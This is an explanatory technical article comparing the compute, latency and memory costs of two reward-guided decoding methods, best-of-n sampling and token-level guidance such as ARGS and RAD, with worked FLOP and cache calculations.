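# The inference cost of reward-guided decoding: sampling whole responses or scoring next tokens

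## What are the two ways to steer a language model with a reward model, and how is their cost counted?

A large language model is a neural network that generates text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Its raw responses vary in quality, and developers usually correct this with further training, which changes the network's parameters (the numbers it learned from data). They can also leave the parameters unchanged and use a second network, the reward model, to score text for helpfulness, safety or some other quality. The program that runs the language model uses those scores while it produces an answer. One copy of the language model can then serve many purposes without another expensive training run for each, but every response takes more computation.

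A reward model can steer a language model in two basic ways. Best-of-n sampling draws n complete responses from the language model and returns the one that the reward model scores highest. Token-level guidance builds a single response, adding a reward-based score to the language model's own score for each possible next token (a word or a piece of a word) before choosing one. *Sailing by the Stars* (Wu, 2025), a survey of learning from rewards, calls the two generate-then-rank and reward-guided decoding. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) makes the same distinction between sequence-level and token-level methods.

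### The reward model and the target

Given a prompt x and the response so far, the frozen model, written π_ref, assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The program picks one at random according to those probabilities, appends it, and runs the network again on the longer text, until the network produces a special token that marks the end. The probability of a whole response y of T tokens is therefore a product, which He, Hayase and colleagues (2026), in *Anchored Decoding*, write in the standard form:

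π_ref(y | x) = π_ref(y₁ | x) × π_ref(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × π_ref(y_T | x, y₁ … y_T−1)

A full-response reward model is usually a language model too, with one change. A small linear layer on top turns the network's internal state at the end-of-sequence token into a single number, r(x, y). Its training data are pairs of responses to the same prompt, with a label for the one that a human preferred. To get from pairs to numbers, developers use the Bradley-Terry model of preference. As *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) sets it out, every item has a hidden strength, and a judge prefers one item to another with a probability that depends on the two strengths. If the strength is e to the power of the reward, the probability that the judge prefers y_w to y_l comes out as σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z). Training then minimises

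loss = −log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l))

over all the labelled pairs. Only the difference between two rewards enters the loss. A reward of 3 means nothing on its own, but a gap of 1 between two responses means a predicted preference of 73%, and a gap of 3 means 95%.

The loss also applies only to the last token, which matters when scoring unfinished text. Nikulkov (2026), in *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions*, trained standard reward models from seven base models of 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. Given two complete responses, the reward models picked the preferred one between 83.9% and 93.5% of the time. Given only the first half of each response, they picked it between 48.0% and 60.1% of the time, where chance is 50%. With extra loss terms for the intermediate tokens, the 32-billion-parameter model reached 88.9% on the same half-responses. The low accuracy therefore came mainly from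 the standard loss, which does not train the model to extract the information already present in unfinished text.

Both methods aim at high reward without moving far from the frozen model. The usual measure of distance is the KL divergence,

KL(π ‖ π_ref) = Σ_y π(y | x) log [π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)],

which is zero when the steered model π gives every response the same probability as the frozen one and grows as they part. A limit on it makes sense because the reward model is only a stand-in for what people want, and a language model that drifts too far tends to get worse at everything the reward does not measure. The formal objective is to maximise the expected reward minus β times the KL divergence, where β sets the price of drifting.

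This problem has an exact solution, and *EXACT* (2026) gives a short derivation. Add a multiplier for the condition that the probabilities sum to one, take the derivative with respect to π(y | x), and set it to zero. What remains is that log [π(y | x)/π_ref(y | x)] must equal r(x, y)/β plus a constant, so

π_target(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) × exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

The target is the original distribution, reweighted by the exponentiated reward. If one response's reward is higher than another's by β, its odds against the other rise by a factor of e. Z(x) is the sum of the numerator over all possible responses. Nobody can compute that sum, because with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens there are more than 10^2,252 strings of exactly 500 tokens. Practical methods therefore approximate the target with less computation.

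### One prompt, two procedures

*Controlled Decoding from Language Models* (Mudgal, Lee and colleagues, 2024) illustrates its method with the prompt "Will this paper get accepted?" and a reward for positive sentiment. The example here uses the same prompt with invented numbers. Suppose the frozen model starts its response with "No" 50% of the time, "Perhaps" 30% of the time and "Yes" 20% of the time, and the reward ranges from 0 for a negative response to 1 for a positive one.

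Best-of-n sampling has three steps, which *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, compresses into one formula, the arg max of r(x, y_i) over the samples:

1. Draw n responses independently from π_ref.
2. Compute r(x, y_i) for each finished response.
3. Return the response with the highest reward.

With n = 4, the model might generate two responses that open with "No" and score 0.05 and 0.15, one "Perhaps" that scores 0.5 and one "Yes" that scores 0.9. The program returns the "Yes" response and discards the other three. If every "Yes" response outscores all the others, best-of-4 returns a "Yes" 59% of the time (1 − 0.8⁴), compared with 20% for a single response. The method is simple and needs no training beyond the reward model. *Efficient Best-of-N policy evaluation for inference-time alignment* (2026) describes it as widely used.

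Token-level guidance needs a score for text that has barely begun. The quantity that fits is the value function V. For a prompt and a partial response, V is the expected final reward if the frozen model finishes the response from there. The procedure is a loop:

1. Run the frozen model on the prompt and the response so far, to get π_ref(z) for each possible next token z.
2. Obtain V for the response as it would stand with z appended.
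3. Sample the next token with probability proportional to π_ref(z) × exp(λV).
4. Append it, and repeat until the end-of-sequence token.

Step 3 adds λV to the language model's log-probability for each candidate token. The number λ sets the strength of the guidance, and λ = 0 leaves the frozen model's probabilities unchanged. If λ is 2 and V is 0.1 after "No", 0.5 after "Perhaps" and 0.9 after "Yes", the weights are 0.5 × e^0.2 = 0.61 for "No", 0.3 × e^1 = 0.82 for "Perhaps" and 0.2 × e^1.8 = 1.21 for "Yes". Dividing each weight by their sum gives probabilities of 23%, 31% and 46%. The program samples one of these tokens, then repeats the loop for the second token.

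Computing V exactly would require averaging over all possible continuations, so in practice a second network, the token scorer, estimates it. Mudgal and colleagues describe two ways to train the scorer. In the simpler one, the frozen model generates many complete responses, and the scorer is then trained to predict each response's final reward from every one of its prefixes.

KL divergence also grows differently under the two procedures. For best-of-n, Mudgal and colleagues use an upper bound of log n − (n − 1)/n, which is 0.64 for n = 4. They report significant overfitting to the reward at divergences above 10, which the bound reaches only at about 60,000 candidates. With token-level guidance, the divergence can keep growing with the length of the response, because by the chain rule that He and colleagues use, the divergences of the single steps add up to that of the whole response. The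 first step above has a divergence of 0.21, and fifty steps of that size would pass 10. A real response would diverge less than that at most steps, because most tokens change the expected reward very little, but λ still has to be chosen to limit the total.

The loop does not generally sample from π_target. Mudgal and colleagues prove that the rule is optimal for an objective that trades reward against KL divergence one token at a time, and they note that this objective is more restrictive than the one for whole responses. *On KL-Regularized Policy Optimization* (2026) proves the exact next-token rule, which multiplies π_ref by the expected value of exp(r/β) over the continuations, rather than by the exponential of the expected reward. Suppose one token always leads to a reward of 0.5 and another leads to 0 or 1 with equal chance. V is 0.5 for both, so guidance by V treats them alike. With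 1/β = 2, the exact weights are e^1 = 2.72 for the first token and (1 + e^2)/2 = 4.19 for the second, so the target multiplies the second token's probability by about 1.5 times as much as the first's. *Soft Policy Optimization* (2025) calls the matching quantity, β times the logarithm of that expectation, a "soft" value function. It lies between the expected reward and the best attainable reward, and approaches V only when β is large and the guidance is therefore weak.

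Chittepu and colleagues point out that the exact rule would require a sum over all future tokens at every step, and token-level methods do not use it. Best-of-n does not match the target exactly either, but Mudgal and colleagues cite a proof that it comes close.

### Counting the cost

Six symbols are enough to count the inference cost. In the running example, the user pastes in the paper's abstract, making a 200-token prompt, and gets a 500-token response.

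| Symbol | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| n | complete candidate responses | 4 |
| k | next tokens scored at each step | 3 |
| T | tokens in the response | 500 |
| L | tokens in the prompt | 200 |
| P | parameters of the language model | 7 billion |
| R | parameters of the reward model or token scorer | 7 billion |

Computation is counted in floating-point operations, or FLOPs, each of which is one addition or multiplication. Each parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition per token processed, so a model with P parameters needs about 2P FLOPs per token. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) gives this rule and adds a term for attention, the operation by which each token uses information from earlier ones. The ratio of the attention term to 2P is the context length divided by twelve times the network's width. For Llama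 2-13B, a 13-billion-parameter model from Meta with a width of 5,120, the attention term adds about 1% at 700 tokens and 13% at 8,192. The 2P estimate is therefore reliable for ordinary chat but less reliable for very long documents.

By this count, writing one response takes about 2P(L + T) FLOPs, and scoring it with a reward model takes about 2R(L + T). With P = R, both come to 9.8 trillion. Besta, Schmidt and colleagues (2026), in *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models*, describe scoring as "considerably cheaper" than generation. This is consistent with the equal FLOP counts because scoring saves time, not arithmetic. They analyse algorithms by their work, the total number of operations, and their depth, the longest chain of operations that have to wait for one another. The reward model processes all 700 tokens of a finished response in parallel, in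 one forward pass (one run of a network over its input). Generating 500 tokens takes 500 forward passes, one after another, because each token depends on the ones before it. Generation therefore involves the same work as scoring but hundreds of times the depth.

Even this assumes that the program stores its intermediate results. For each token, a network computes keys and values, which are lists of numbers that attention uses when processing later tokens. They do not change as the text grows, so the program can save them in a key-value cache. Without the cache, the network would have to process the entire text again for each new token, and the 500 passes in the example would process 224,750 tokens in total instead of 699. *All About Transformer Inference*, a chapter of *How To Scale Your Model*, an online guide to running large models, divides generation into two phases. Prefill processes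 the whole prompt in parallel and fills the cache. Decoding then feeds in one new token per pass.

Decoding uses the hardware poorly because, to process a single token, the chip must fetch every parameter from memory and then use it for only two operations. In *Human-Less LLM Serving*, Lian, Chen and colleagues (2026) calculate the limits for a 7-billion-parameter model on an NVIDIA A100, a data-centre chip. At two bytes each, the parameters occupy 14 GB, and the memory delivers 2,039 GB per second, so one pass takes at least about 7 milliseconds and a lone user gets at most about 145 tokens per second. The chip's arithmetic units could handle more than 10,000 tokens per second. At these limits, decoding the response in the running example takes 3.4 seconds, and scoring it with an equally large reward model takes 0.03 seconds. Real systems fall short of both limits, but the hundredfold gap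 is large enough that decoding should still take much longer than scoring.

A forward pass is thus an unreliable unit of measurement. The pass over 700 tokens does 700 times the arithmetic of the pass over one, but takes between four and five times as long. Counts of "calls to the reward model" are comparable only if the calls process similar amounts of new text. Passes also involve fixed delays. Epoch AI's *Inference Economics of Language Models* divides the time of a pass into arithmetic, memory traffic, network traffic and a fixed latency, such as the 30 microseconds that one common exchange between chips takes even for a single byte. A small scorer that runs at every token incurs these delays at every token. He et al., who run a 1.8-billion-parameter model beside a 70-billion-parameter one at each step, report an overhead of about 1.1 times, although the small model adds less than 3%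 to the parameters. Some of that difference may come from their method's own calculations between steps.

Latency is the time a user waits for a response. It consists of the time to first token, which is the wait before any text appears, plus the time for each later token. Lian and colleagues give the usual targets in chat as 0.5 to 2 seconds for the first token and 50 to 100 milliseconds for each one after it. Best-of-n can't show any text until it has chosen a response, so its time to first token is nearly its whole latency. Token-level guidance can show text as it generates it.

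Throughput is the number of tokens or responses that a machine produces per second across all its users. Batching raises it because responses that advance together share each fetch of the parameters. *How To Scale Your Model* calculates that Google's TPU v5e chip must process about 240 tokens together before arithmetic becomes the limit. Prefill exceeds that number with any prompt of moderate length, but decoding would need about 240 simultaneous responses to reach it. *Benchmarking LLM Inference on Desktop-Scale NVIDIA Grace Blackwell Clusters* (2026) describes the same division on current hardware, where compute typically limits the processing of long prompts and memory bandwidth typically limits decoding in small batches.

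Memory limits the batch size, because each response in the batch needs its own key-value cache. For Llama 2-13B, a cache of 8,192 tokens takes 6.7 GB, so four of them take more memory than the model's 26 GB of parameters. The chip must also read the caches at every step, which uses bandwidth. In the guide's calculation for eight TPU v5e chips with caches of that length, a step takes 5.0 milliseconds for one response and 12.1 for eight, so throughput rises from 201 to 659 tokens per second, well short of eightfold. With caches one fifth the size, as in later designs, a step for eight takes 5.6 milliseconds and throughput reaches 1,429 tokens per second. The n candidates in best-of-n form such a batch, and how much they add to the waiting time depends on how much of the machine was idle before they arrived.

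## What does best-of-n sampling cost as responses get longer and candidates more numerous?

Idle hardware can absorb much of the waiting time that extra candidates cause, but it can't reduce the arithmetic. The language model processes the prompt (2PL FLOPs) and generates n responses of T tokens each (2PnT). The reward model then reads every finished response together with the prompt, which takes 2R(L + T) for each. The total is

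cost = 2PL + 2PnT + 2Rn(L + T)

All n candidates start from the same prompt, so the language model processes it once, and each candidate continues from the resulting key-value cache. *A Simple Model of Inference Scaling Laws* (2024) uses the same count for generation, adapted from *Large Language Monkeys* (2024), a study of repeated sampling. Candidates differ in length, so nT stands for the sum of their lengths. *AVIS* (2026), which applies repeated sampling to models that read both images and text, proves the formula in that form and reports 8.7 times as many generated tokens with nine samples as with one.

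In the running example (four candidates of 500 tokens, a 200-token prompt, and a language model and reward model of 7 billion parameters each), processing the prompt takes 2.8 trillion FLOPs, generating the candidates takes 28 trillion, and scoring them takes 39.2 trillion. The total of 70 trillion is about seven times the 9.8 trillion needed for a single unscored response. The ratio is well above four, the number of candidates, because scoring with a reward model as large as the language model takes more compute than generating the candidates. A reward model of 1 billion parameters would reduce the total to 36.4 trillion, or 3.7 times a single response.

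### Long prompts

The balance changes when the prompt is much longer than the response, as when a user pastes in a paper and asks for a summary. The table shows the compute used by best-of-4 in trillions of FLOPs, excluding attention for now.

| | 200-token prompt | 8,000-token prompt |
|---|---|---|
| One response, no scoring | 9.8 | 119 |
| Four, each model rereads the prompt for every candidate | 78.4 | 952 |
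| Four, only the language model shares the prompt | 70.0 | 616 |
| Four, both models share the prompt | 61.6 | 280 |

Sharing the prompt hardly matters when it is short. With the long prompt, sharing reduces the compute from eight times that of a single response to 2.4 times. Half of the saving comes from the reward model, which otherwise reads the same 8,000 tokens four times to judge 500 new ones each time. Both the reward model and the language model can share the prompt because, as *How To Scale Your Model* explains in describing prefix caching, two texts that begin alike have identical caches up to the point where they differ.

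Whether candidates share the processing of the prompt depends on the software. *Share More, Search Less* (2026) counts independent samples as separate requests that each process the full prompt, and a program that simply sends the same prompt n times may well process it n times. *RKSC* (2026) timed sharing on five models of 7 to 10 billion parameters. Sharing a beginning of about 1,024 tokens among eight candidates saved between 445 and 627 milliseconds per call, and the paper estimates that sharing is worthwhile with two or more candidates.

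A scorer can save even more computation by reusing the language model's cache. *KV-PRM* (2026) does this for process reward models, which score the steps of a solution rather than the finished text. Its scorer processes a single token that attends to the stored keys and values, instead of processing the whole text again. This cut the arithmetic of scoring by a factor of roughly 900 to 4,900 and its latency by a factor of 15 to 37, while preserving or improving accuracy. An ordinary reward model can't use the cache, because the keys and values were computed with an unrelated network's parameters. The 2Rn(L + T) term therefore applies to the usual arrangement of two separate models, and a scorer trained to use the language model's cache could nearly remove it.

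### Long responses

So far the cost is linear in both n and T. Attention adds a term that isn't. *AgentTTS* (2025) puts it at about 4 × layers × width × t FLOPs for a new token with t tokens before it. Summing over the prompt and then over each candidate gives, for generation,

attention ≈ 2 × layers × width × [L² + n(T² + 2LT)]

The T² term arises because each response token attends to all the earlier ones. The 2LT term remains even when the candidates share the prompt, because the model then processes the prompt only once but each candidate's tokens must still attend to it.

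In a model with 8 billion parameters, 32 layers and a width of 4,096, the dimensions of Meta's Llama 3 8B, attention adds 1.5% to the 2PT of ordinary arithmetic for a 500-token response to a 200-token prompt. It adds 53% for a response of 32,000 tokens, which reasoning models can reach, and at about 61,000 tokens it equals the rest of the arithmetic. Generating 32,000 tokens instead of 500 therefore takes about 97 times the arithmetic for 64 times the length. The reward model's arithmetic includes the same quadratic term when it processes the response.

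*Kinetics* (2025), which studied models of 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, goes further and finds that attention, rather than the number of parameters, dominates the cost of best-of-n and of long reasoning. Its result differs because it counts memory access as well as arithmetic, and long caches require a lot of memory traffic for very little arithmetic. That traffic also determines how many candidates can run in parallel.

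### Why sixteen candidates take little longer than one

To generate one token for each of n candidates, the chip reads the model's parameters once and each candidate's cache once. While the arithmetic units keep up, How To Scale Your Model gives the minimum time for a step as

step time = (parameter bytes + n × cache bytes) / memory bandwidth

The parameters of the 8-billion-parameter model occupy 16 GB at two bytes each. Each candidate's cache, including the prompt, averages 0.06 GB over a 500-token response. On an A100, which reads 2,039 GB per second, a decoding step takes 7.9 milliseconds for one candidate and 8.3 for sixteen. Generating all sixteen responses together therefore takes 4.2 seconds, about 6% longer than the 3.9 seconds for one.

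Two things limit how many candidates a chip can generate together with little added time, and the first is arithmetic. Dividing the A100's peak of 312 trillion FLOPs per second by its memory bandwidth gives about 150 tokens per step, beyond which the arithmetic takes longer than reading the parameters. This agrees well with *Fast and Accurate Causal Parallel Decoding Using Jacobi Forcing* (Hu, Kou and colleagues, 2025), which timed generation while varying the number of tokens that the chip processed together. The time stayed nearly constant up to about 128 tokens on an A100 and about 256 on the more recent H200 and B200. It then began to increase, at a rate the paper describes as roughly linear.

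They worked with 7-billion-parameter models and a decoding method that guesses a block of upcoming tokens and corrects the whole block in parallel, so the tokens belonged to the same response and shared a cache. In best-of-n, by contrast, each candidate has its own cache. For 256 candidates in the example above, the caches together average 15 GB, almost as much as the parameters, and reading them nearly doubles the time of a step even if the arithmetic adds no time. The figure of 256 is therefore better read as an upper limit, for short responses, on how many candidates can be generated without slowing each step.

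Cache reading also limits how many candidates can be added with little extra time, and a bigger batch does not relieve this limit. *Mind the Memory Gap* (2025) found that attention performs only 0.5 to 1 operation per byte it reads, and that this ratio stays nearly constant as the batch grows, while for the matrix multiplications it rises. *HiKV* (2026) reports the effect on Llama 3 8B with long contexts, where the caches account for around 20% of memory traffic with one response in progress and over 90% with 64. With responses of 32,000 tokens, the step time on an A100 would average 24.5 milliseconds for sixteen candidates, 2.8 times the 8.9 milliseconds for one, but the memory calculation below shows that sixteen such candidates don't fit on the card.

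Real machines fall short of these limits in a way that favours best-of-n. *Memory-Bound but Not Bandwidth-Limited* (2026) tested models of 7 to 8 billion parameters writing one response at a time, and measured 27% of peak memory bandwidth on an H100 and about 81% on the much slower L4. The paper attributes the H100's shortfall to the time the host processor takes to launch each small piece of work. A batch of sixteen should need about as many launches as a single response, so the GPU can also process extra candidates in time it would otherwise spend waiting for launches.

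Few papers directly compare the latency of sampling n responses with that of sampling one. Sun, Haider and colleagues (2024), in *Fast Best-of-N Decoding via Speculative Rejection*, state that latency is largely unaffected by n as long as the batch fits. *Power-SMC* (2026) comes close to testing this. Its method generates 64 sequences in parallel and periodically replaces weak ones with copies of stronger ones. Across three models of 4 and 7 billion parameters and four benchmarks, it took between 0.76 and 2.10 times as long as ordinary decoding. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Sampling-Efficient Test-Time Scaling*, report a less favourable result. Abandoning all but one candidate early in the response cut latency by nearly half, and by more as n grew, so the full batch must have been considerably slower than a single response. They used a general-purpose library rather than a specialised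 serving system, which may explain part of the difference.

All of this assumes that the hardware has spare capacity, but a busy server already fills its batches with other people's requests. Jacobson, Xie and Frazier (2026), in *Latency-Aware Adaptive Best-of-N*, describe two extremes. If the server can decode all n candidates at once, the wait barely depends on n. If it is full, some candidates queue, and the wait approaches the sum of their decoding times. Their main simulations assume that half of the latency of an 80-candidate batch grows in proportion to batch size, because they expect typical servers to lie somewhere between these extremes. They leave testing on a live server to future work. However long the wait, n candidates on a full server take up n places that could have gone to n users.

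### The longest candidate and the first word

The amount of computation depends on the candidates' average length, but the wait depends on the longest candidate, because the program can't choose until all of them are finished. If response lengths follow a bell curve around 500 tokens with a standard deviation of 150, the longest of four averages about 650 tokens, the longest of sixteen about 765, and the longest of 64 about 850. For sixteen candidates, the extra length adds about 50% to the wait, far more than the 6% from slower steps. Continuous batching, which gives a finished response's place to the next request in the queue, keeps the hardware in use in the meantime but doesn't shorten the user's wait.

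Scoring comes after generation, and batching doesn't speed it up because a reward model's pass over 700 tokens already keeps the arithmetic units busy. Scoring time therefore grows in proportion to n, while generation time stays nearly flat. At the A100's limits, scoring four responses with the 7-billion-parameter reward model takes 0.13 seconds, compared with 3.4 seconds to generate them. Scoring a hundred takes about 3 seconds, nearly as long as generating them. A smaller reward model, or a second chip that scores each candidate as it finishes, would shorten this.

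Of the drawbacks of best-of-n, users notice the delay before the first word most. In ordinary decoding, as ACM Queue explains, the time to first token depends on how long the prompt takes to process. *More Bang for the Buck* (2026) cites a benchmark in which Llama 3.1 8B on an H100 takes 29 milliseconds to process a 128-token prompt and 22 milliseconds to generate each token after it. At that speed, a user who receives a single 500-token response sees text almost at once and can read along for the next 11 seconds. With best-of-n, the same user sees nothing for at least those 11 seconds, waits further for the longest candidate and the scoring, and then receives the whole response at once. For a response of this length on this hardware, any n above one misses the usual chat target of at most two seconds, because the system must finish a response before it can show any text.

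Sharing a short prompt saves little time because, by the same figures, processing 128 prompt tokens takes about as long as generating one or two.

### When memory runs out

How many candidates fit on a card depends on the size of their caches, for which *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) gives the standard formula. Attention runs in parallel units called heads, and for each token the model stores a key and a value per layer and per key-value head:

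bytes per token = 2 × layers × key-value heads × head width × bytes per number

The 8-billion-parameter model has 32 layers and 8 key-value heads of width 128, so its key-value cache takes about 131 KB per token with 16-bit numbers. Sixteen candidates of 500 tokens need about 1 GB of cache. Sixteen candidates of 32,000 tokens need about 67 GB, and the 16 GB of parameters bring the total to 83 GB, more than an 80 GB card can hold. The card has room for more than 900 candidates of 500 tokens, but at most fifteen of 32,000 tokens, or eleven if a reward model of the same size is also loaded.

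Larger models reach the memory limit sooner. *FlashAccel* (2026) describes a case where the parameters take 64 GB and leave 16 GB for caches. At 8,000 tokens, each response's cache takes about 2 GB, so the batch can hold at most eight responses.

A long prompt adds to the total memory only once if the program stores a single copy for all the candidates. *Selection-Based Structured Reasoning* (2026) calculates the memory in that case by multiplying the bytes per token by the combined length of the prompt and all the candidates, which in the notation used here is L + nT rather than n(L + T). For a 30,000-token prompt and sixteen responses of 500 tokens, that is 5 GB instead of 64 GB. A program that processes the prompt once may still store many copies of it, as *Power-SMC* does when it copies the cache to all 64 sequences. *OneTrans-GSR* (2026), a system that ranks items for recommendation,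 keeps one prompt cache for all its parallel samples and a small private cache for each. Its prompts make up most of the sequence, so copies of them would have taken up most of the memory.

When the caches no longer fit, the operator can add hardware or run the candidates in successive batches. Besta and colleagues explain that generating fewer samples at a time lowers peak memory but lengthens the chain of steps that must run in sequence. For the sixteen responses of 32,000 tokens, the step-time formula gives about 8.6 minutes for a batch of eight on one A100. One card would therefore need about 17 minutes to run two batches, while two cards working in parallel would finish all sixteen responses in about 8.6 minutes. A single response generated alone would take 4.7 minutes. *FlashAccel* notes that splitting a model's parameters across several chips also adds system complexity and communication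 between the chips.

The limit applies only to peak memory use. Caches start small, so a batch that would eventually overflow memory leaves most of it empty at the start, and a candidate that finishes early frees its share of memory. Sun and colleagues based their method, Speculative Rejection, on this observation. It starts with far more candidates than memory could hold to completion and drops weak ones as memory fills.

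### How many candidates people use

Theoretical work often measures the resources best-of-n uses by n alone, as *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (Sriraman and Block, 2026) does. For responses of a fixed length, n tracks the amount of arithmetic well. But it doesn't measure latency or memory. With n = 16, the cache can be 1 GB or 67 GB.

Sun and colleagues put practical values of n at 4 to 128. More recent experiments mostly stay in or near that range. Wang and colleagues tested 3 to 50 candidates on 80 GB A100s, and Jacobson and colleagues use 40 as their reference point, although they simulate batches of up to 320. Companies seldom publish the n they use in their products, so how much compute best-of-n uses in deployment remains largely unknown.

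Research that tries to match the quality of further training uses many more candidates. Sun and colleagues cite values from 1,000 to 60,000 and call them impractical because they would require dozens or hundreds of accelerators. The memory formula supports their estimate. A thousand candidates of 500 tokens take 66 GB of cache, slightly more than an 80 GB card has free after loading the 8-billion-parameter model. Sixty thousand take 3.9 TB, the free memory of 62 such cards, to produce one answer. Each additional candidate also improves the expected result by less than the one before.

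## What does it cost to score candidate tokens one by one?

Token-level guidance generates a single response, so it discards no finished responses. Its extra computation goes into choosing each token. The most direct method, candidate-by-candidate scoring, appends each of the k most likely next tokens to the text so far and runs the scorer on all k results. The amount of computation depends on k, but much more on how the program runs the scorer.

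Khanov, Burapacheep and Li (2024), in *ARGS*, applied the idea with an ordinary full-response reward model. One step of ARGS, short for "alignment as reward-guided search", goes as follows:

1. Run the language model on the text so far and keep the k tokens with the highest probability.
2. Append each of them to the text, which gives k texts that differ only in their last token.
3. Run the reward model on each of the k texts.
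4. Multiply each reward by a weight w and add it to the language model's own score for the token.
5. Pick the token with the highest total, or sample one with probability proportional to exp(total/τ), where the temperature τ controls how random the choice is. Then return to step 1.

In the earlier example, the probabilities were 50% for "No", 30% for "Perhaps" and 20% for "Yes", and the scores were 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9. The log-probabilities are −0.69, −1.20 and −1.61, and adding the scores multiplied by w = 1.5 gives totals of −0.54, −0.45 and −0.26. Greedy selection therefore picks "Yes", the least likely of the three, and sampling at τ = 1 picks it 39% of the time. A token outside the top k cannot be picked, however high its reward would have been.

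Khanov and colleagues used ARGS to guide a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model, with k = 10 and a reward model they had trained from the same network. They report an average reward 19.56% higher than with greedy decoding, though they measured it with the same reward model that guided the text. That model's scores for unfinished text may be unreliable, because Rashid, Wu and colleagues (2024) prove in *A Critical Look at Tokenwise Reward-Guided Text Generation* that the standard training loss lets such scores take any value. Researchers still use ARGS as a baseline. *Gradient-Guided Reward Optimization for Inference-time Alignment* (2026), for example, runs it with k = 25.

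### Rereading the text at every step

The simplest program hands the scorer a complete text each time and gets back a number. At step t, each of the k texts contains the prompt and t response tokens, so over the whole response the scorer processes

k × [LT + T(T + 1)/2] tokens

The second term grows as kT², and it is the larger of the two once the response is more than twice as long as the prompt. In the running example, with k = 3, the scorer processes 675,750 tokens to guide a 500-token response. For a 7-billion-parameter scorer, that takes about 9,460 trillion FLOPs, or 965 times the 9.8 trillion used to generate the response without guidance. With k = 10, it takes about 3,200 times as many.

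A long prompt increases the count further, because the scorer also reprocesses the prompt. With the 8,000-token prompt from the previous section and k = 3, the total is 12.4 million tokens.

Batching the k texts saves little time, for the same reason that batching doesn't speed up the scoring of finished responses. In the running example, decoding takes 3.4 seconds. Scoring at an A100's peak rate adds at least 30 seconds with k = 3 and at least 101 seconds with k = 10.

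### Keeping the scorer's cache

Nearly all of that work is repetition, and Deng and Raffel (2023), in *Reward-Augmented Decoding*, removed it. Their method, RAD, uses a scorer with causal attention, in which each token attends only to the tokens before it. Appending a token then leaves every earlier result unchanged, so the program can store the scorer's keys and values just as it stores the language model's. At each step the scorer processes k new tokens, one per candidate. Once the program has chosen, it keeps the keys and values of the chosen token and drops the other k − 1. Over the whole response the scorer processes

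L + kT tokens

which is 1,700 in the running example instead of 675,750. Adding the language model's own work gives

cost = 2P(L + T) + 2R(L + kT)

This comes to 33.6 trillion FLOPs for k = 3, or 3.4 times as many as the unguided response takes, and 82.6 trillion for k = 10, or 8.4 times as many.

The waiting time hardly depends on k. Each step runs a forward pass through the language model, then one through the scorer. When the models are equally large, the two passes take about the same time, because both are limited by how fast the parameters can be fetched. At the A100's limits, the 500-token response takes about 6.9 seconds instead of 3.4. Khanov and colleagues measured a similar slowdown, by a factor of 1.9, on a smaller model with k = 10.

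Deng and Raffel count tokens processed, while Khanov and colleagues count the comparisons that attention makes between each new token and every token before it. Deng and Raffel give O(km²) for rereading the text at each step and O(km) for caching, where m is the length of the response. Khanov and colleagues give O(km²) for ARGS, which is easy to mistake for the rereading figure but assumes a cache. If ARGS reread the text at each step, attention would make O(km³) comparisons. For responses of ordinary chat length, where attention adds little computation, the token count is the better guide.

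RAD's scorer also differs from the reward model in ARGS in how it learned its job. Deng and Raffel took texts with a label between 0 and 1 for the amount of some attribute, such as toxicity, and trained the scorer to predict the label after every token. The loss for a text of l tokens is

loss = Σ t × (r_t − r̂)² / [l(l + 1)/2]

where r_t is the scorer's prediction after t tokens and r̂ is the label. Every unfinished version of the text counts, and longer ones count more. During generation, RAD applies the usual reweighting to the k candidates, with the scorer's prediction in place of V and a strength called β in place of λ.

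### Rebuilding RAD's cost table

With GPT-2 Small as the scorer, Deng and Raffel put the cost of RAD at 3.4 times plain decoding for GPT-2 Large and 1.03 times for LLaMA 65B. Both figures are calculations, and a reader can rebuild them. Leaving the prompt aside, the language model needs 2P FLOPs per token and the scorer 2kR, so the ratio of guided to plain decoding is

1 + kR/P

The paper's appendix uses k = 20 and estimates the number of parameters as 12 × layers × width². This omits the table of vectors for the vocabulary, because looking up a vector takes almost no arithmetic. GPT-2 Small has 12 layers and a width of 768, so it counts as 85 million parameters instead of its usual 124 million. GPT-2 Large, with 36 layers and a width of 1,280, counts as 708 million. The ratio is then 1 + 20 × 85/708 = 3.4. Using 124 million for the scorer gives 4.5, which could make the figure in the table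 look like an error.

The appendix also lists the arithmetic for three LLaMA sizes between these two. The formula fills in the ratios:

| Language model | Plain decoding, billion FLOPs per token | With RAD, k = 20 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large | 1.42 | 4.81 | 3.4 |
| LLaMA 7B | 12.89 | 16.28 | 1.26 |
| LLaMA 13B | 25.17 | 28.56 | 1.14 |
| LLaMA 33B | 63.80 | 67.19 | 1.05 |
| LLaMA 65B | 128.85 | 132.25 | 1.03 |

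The scorer uses 3.4 billion FLOPs in every row. RAD's relative overhead is tiny in the bottom row only because the language model there is about 760 times as large as the scorer.

The 1.03 figure is therefore dated. Deng and Raffel tested toxicity and sentiment in continuations of up to 20 tokens, which a very small network can judge. Reward models for general helpfulness are usually much bigger. *Gradient-Guided Reward Optimization for Inference-time Alignment* uses one with 8 billion parameters, among others. If such a model scored 25 candidates per step for a language model of the same size, the formula would give 26 times the compute of plain decoding. A smaller scorer may be good enough, however. Khanov and colleagues found that a reward model with 125 million parameters guided their models about as well as one with 350 million.

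The formula also simplifies the LLaMA rows by counting one GPT-2 token for each LLaMA token. The two models divide text into tokens differently, so one LLaMA token can correspond to several GPT-2 tokens. Deng and Raffel suspect that this mismatch also distorts the scores, and they recommend a scorer from the same family as the language model.

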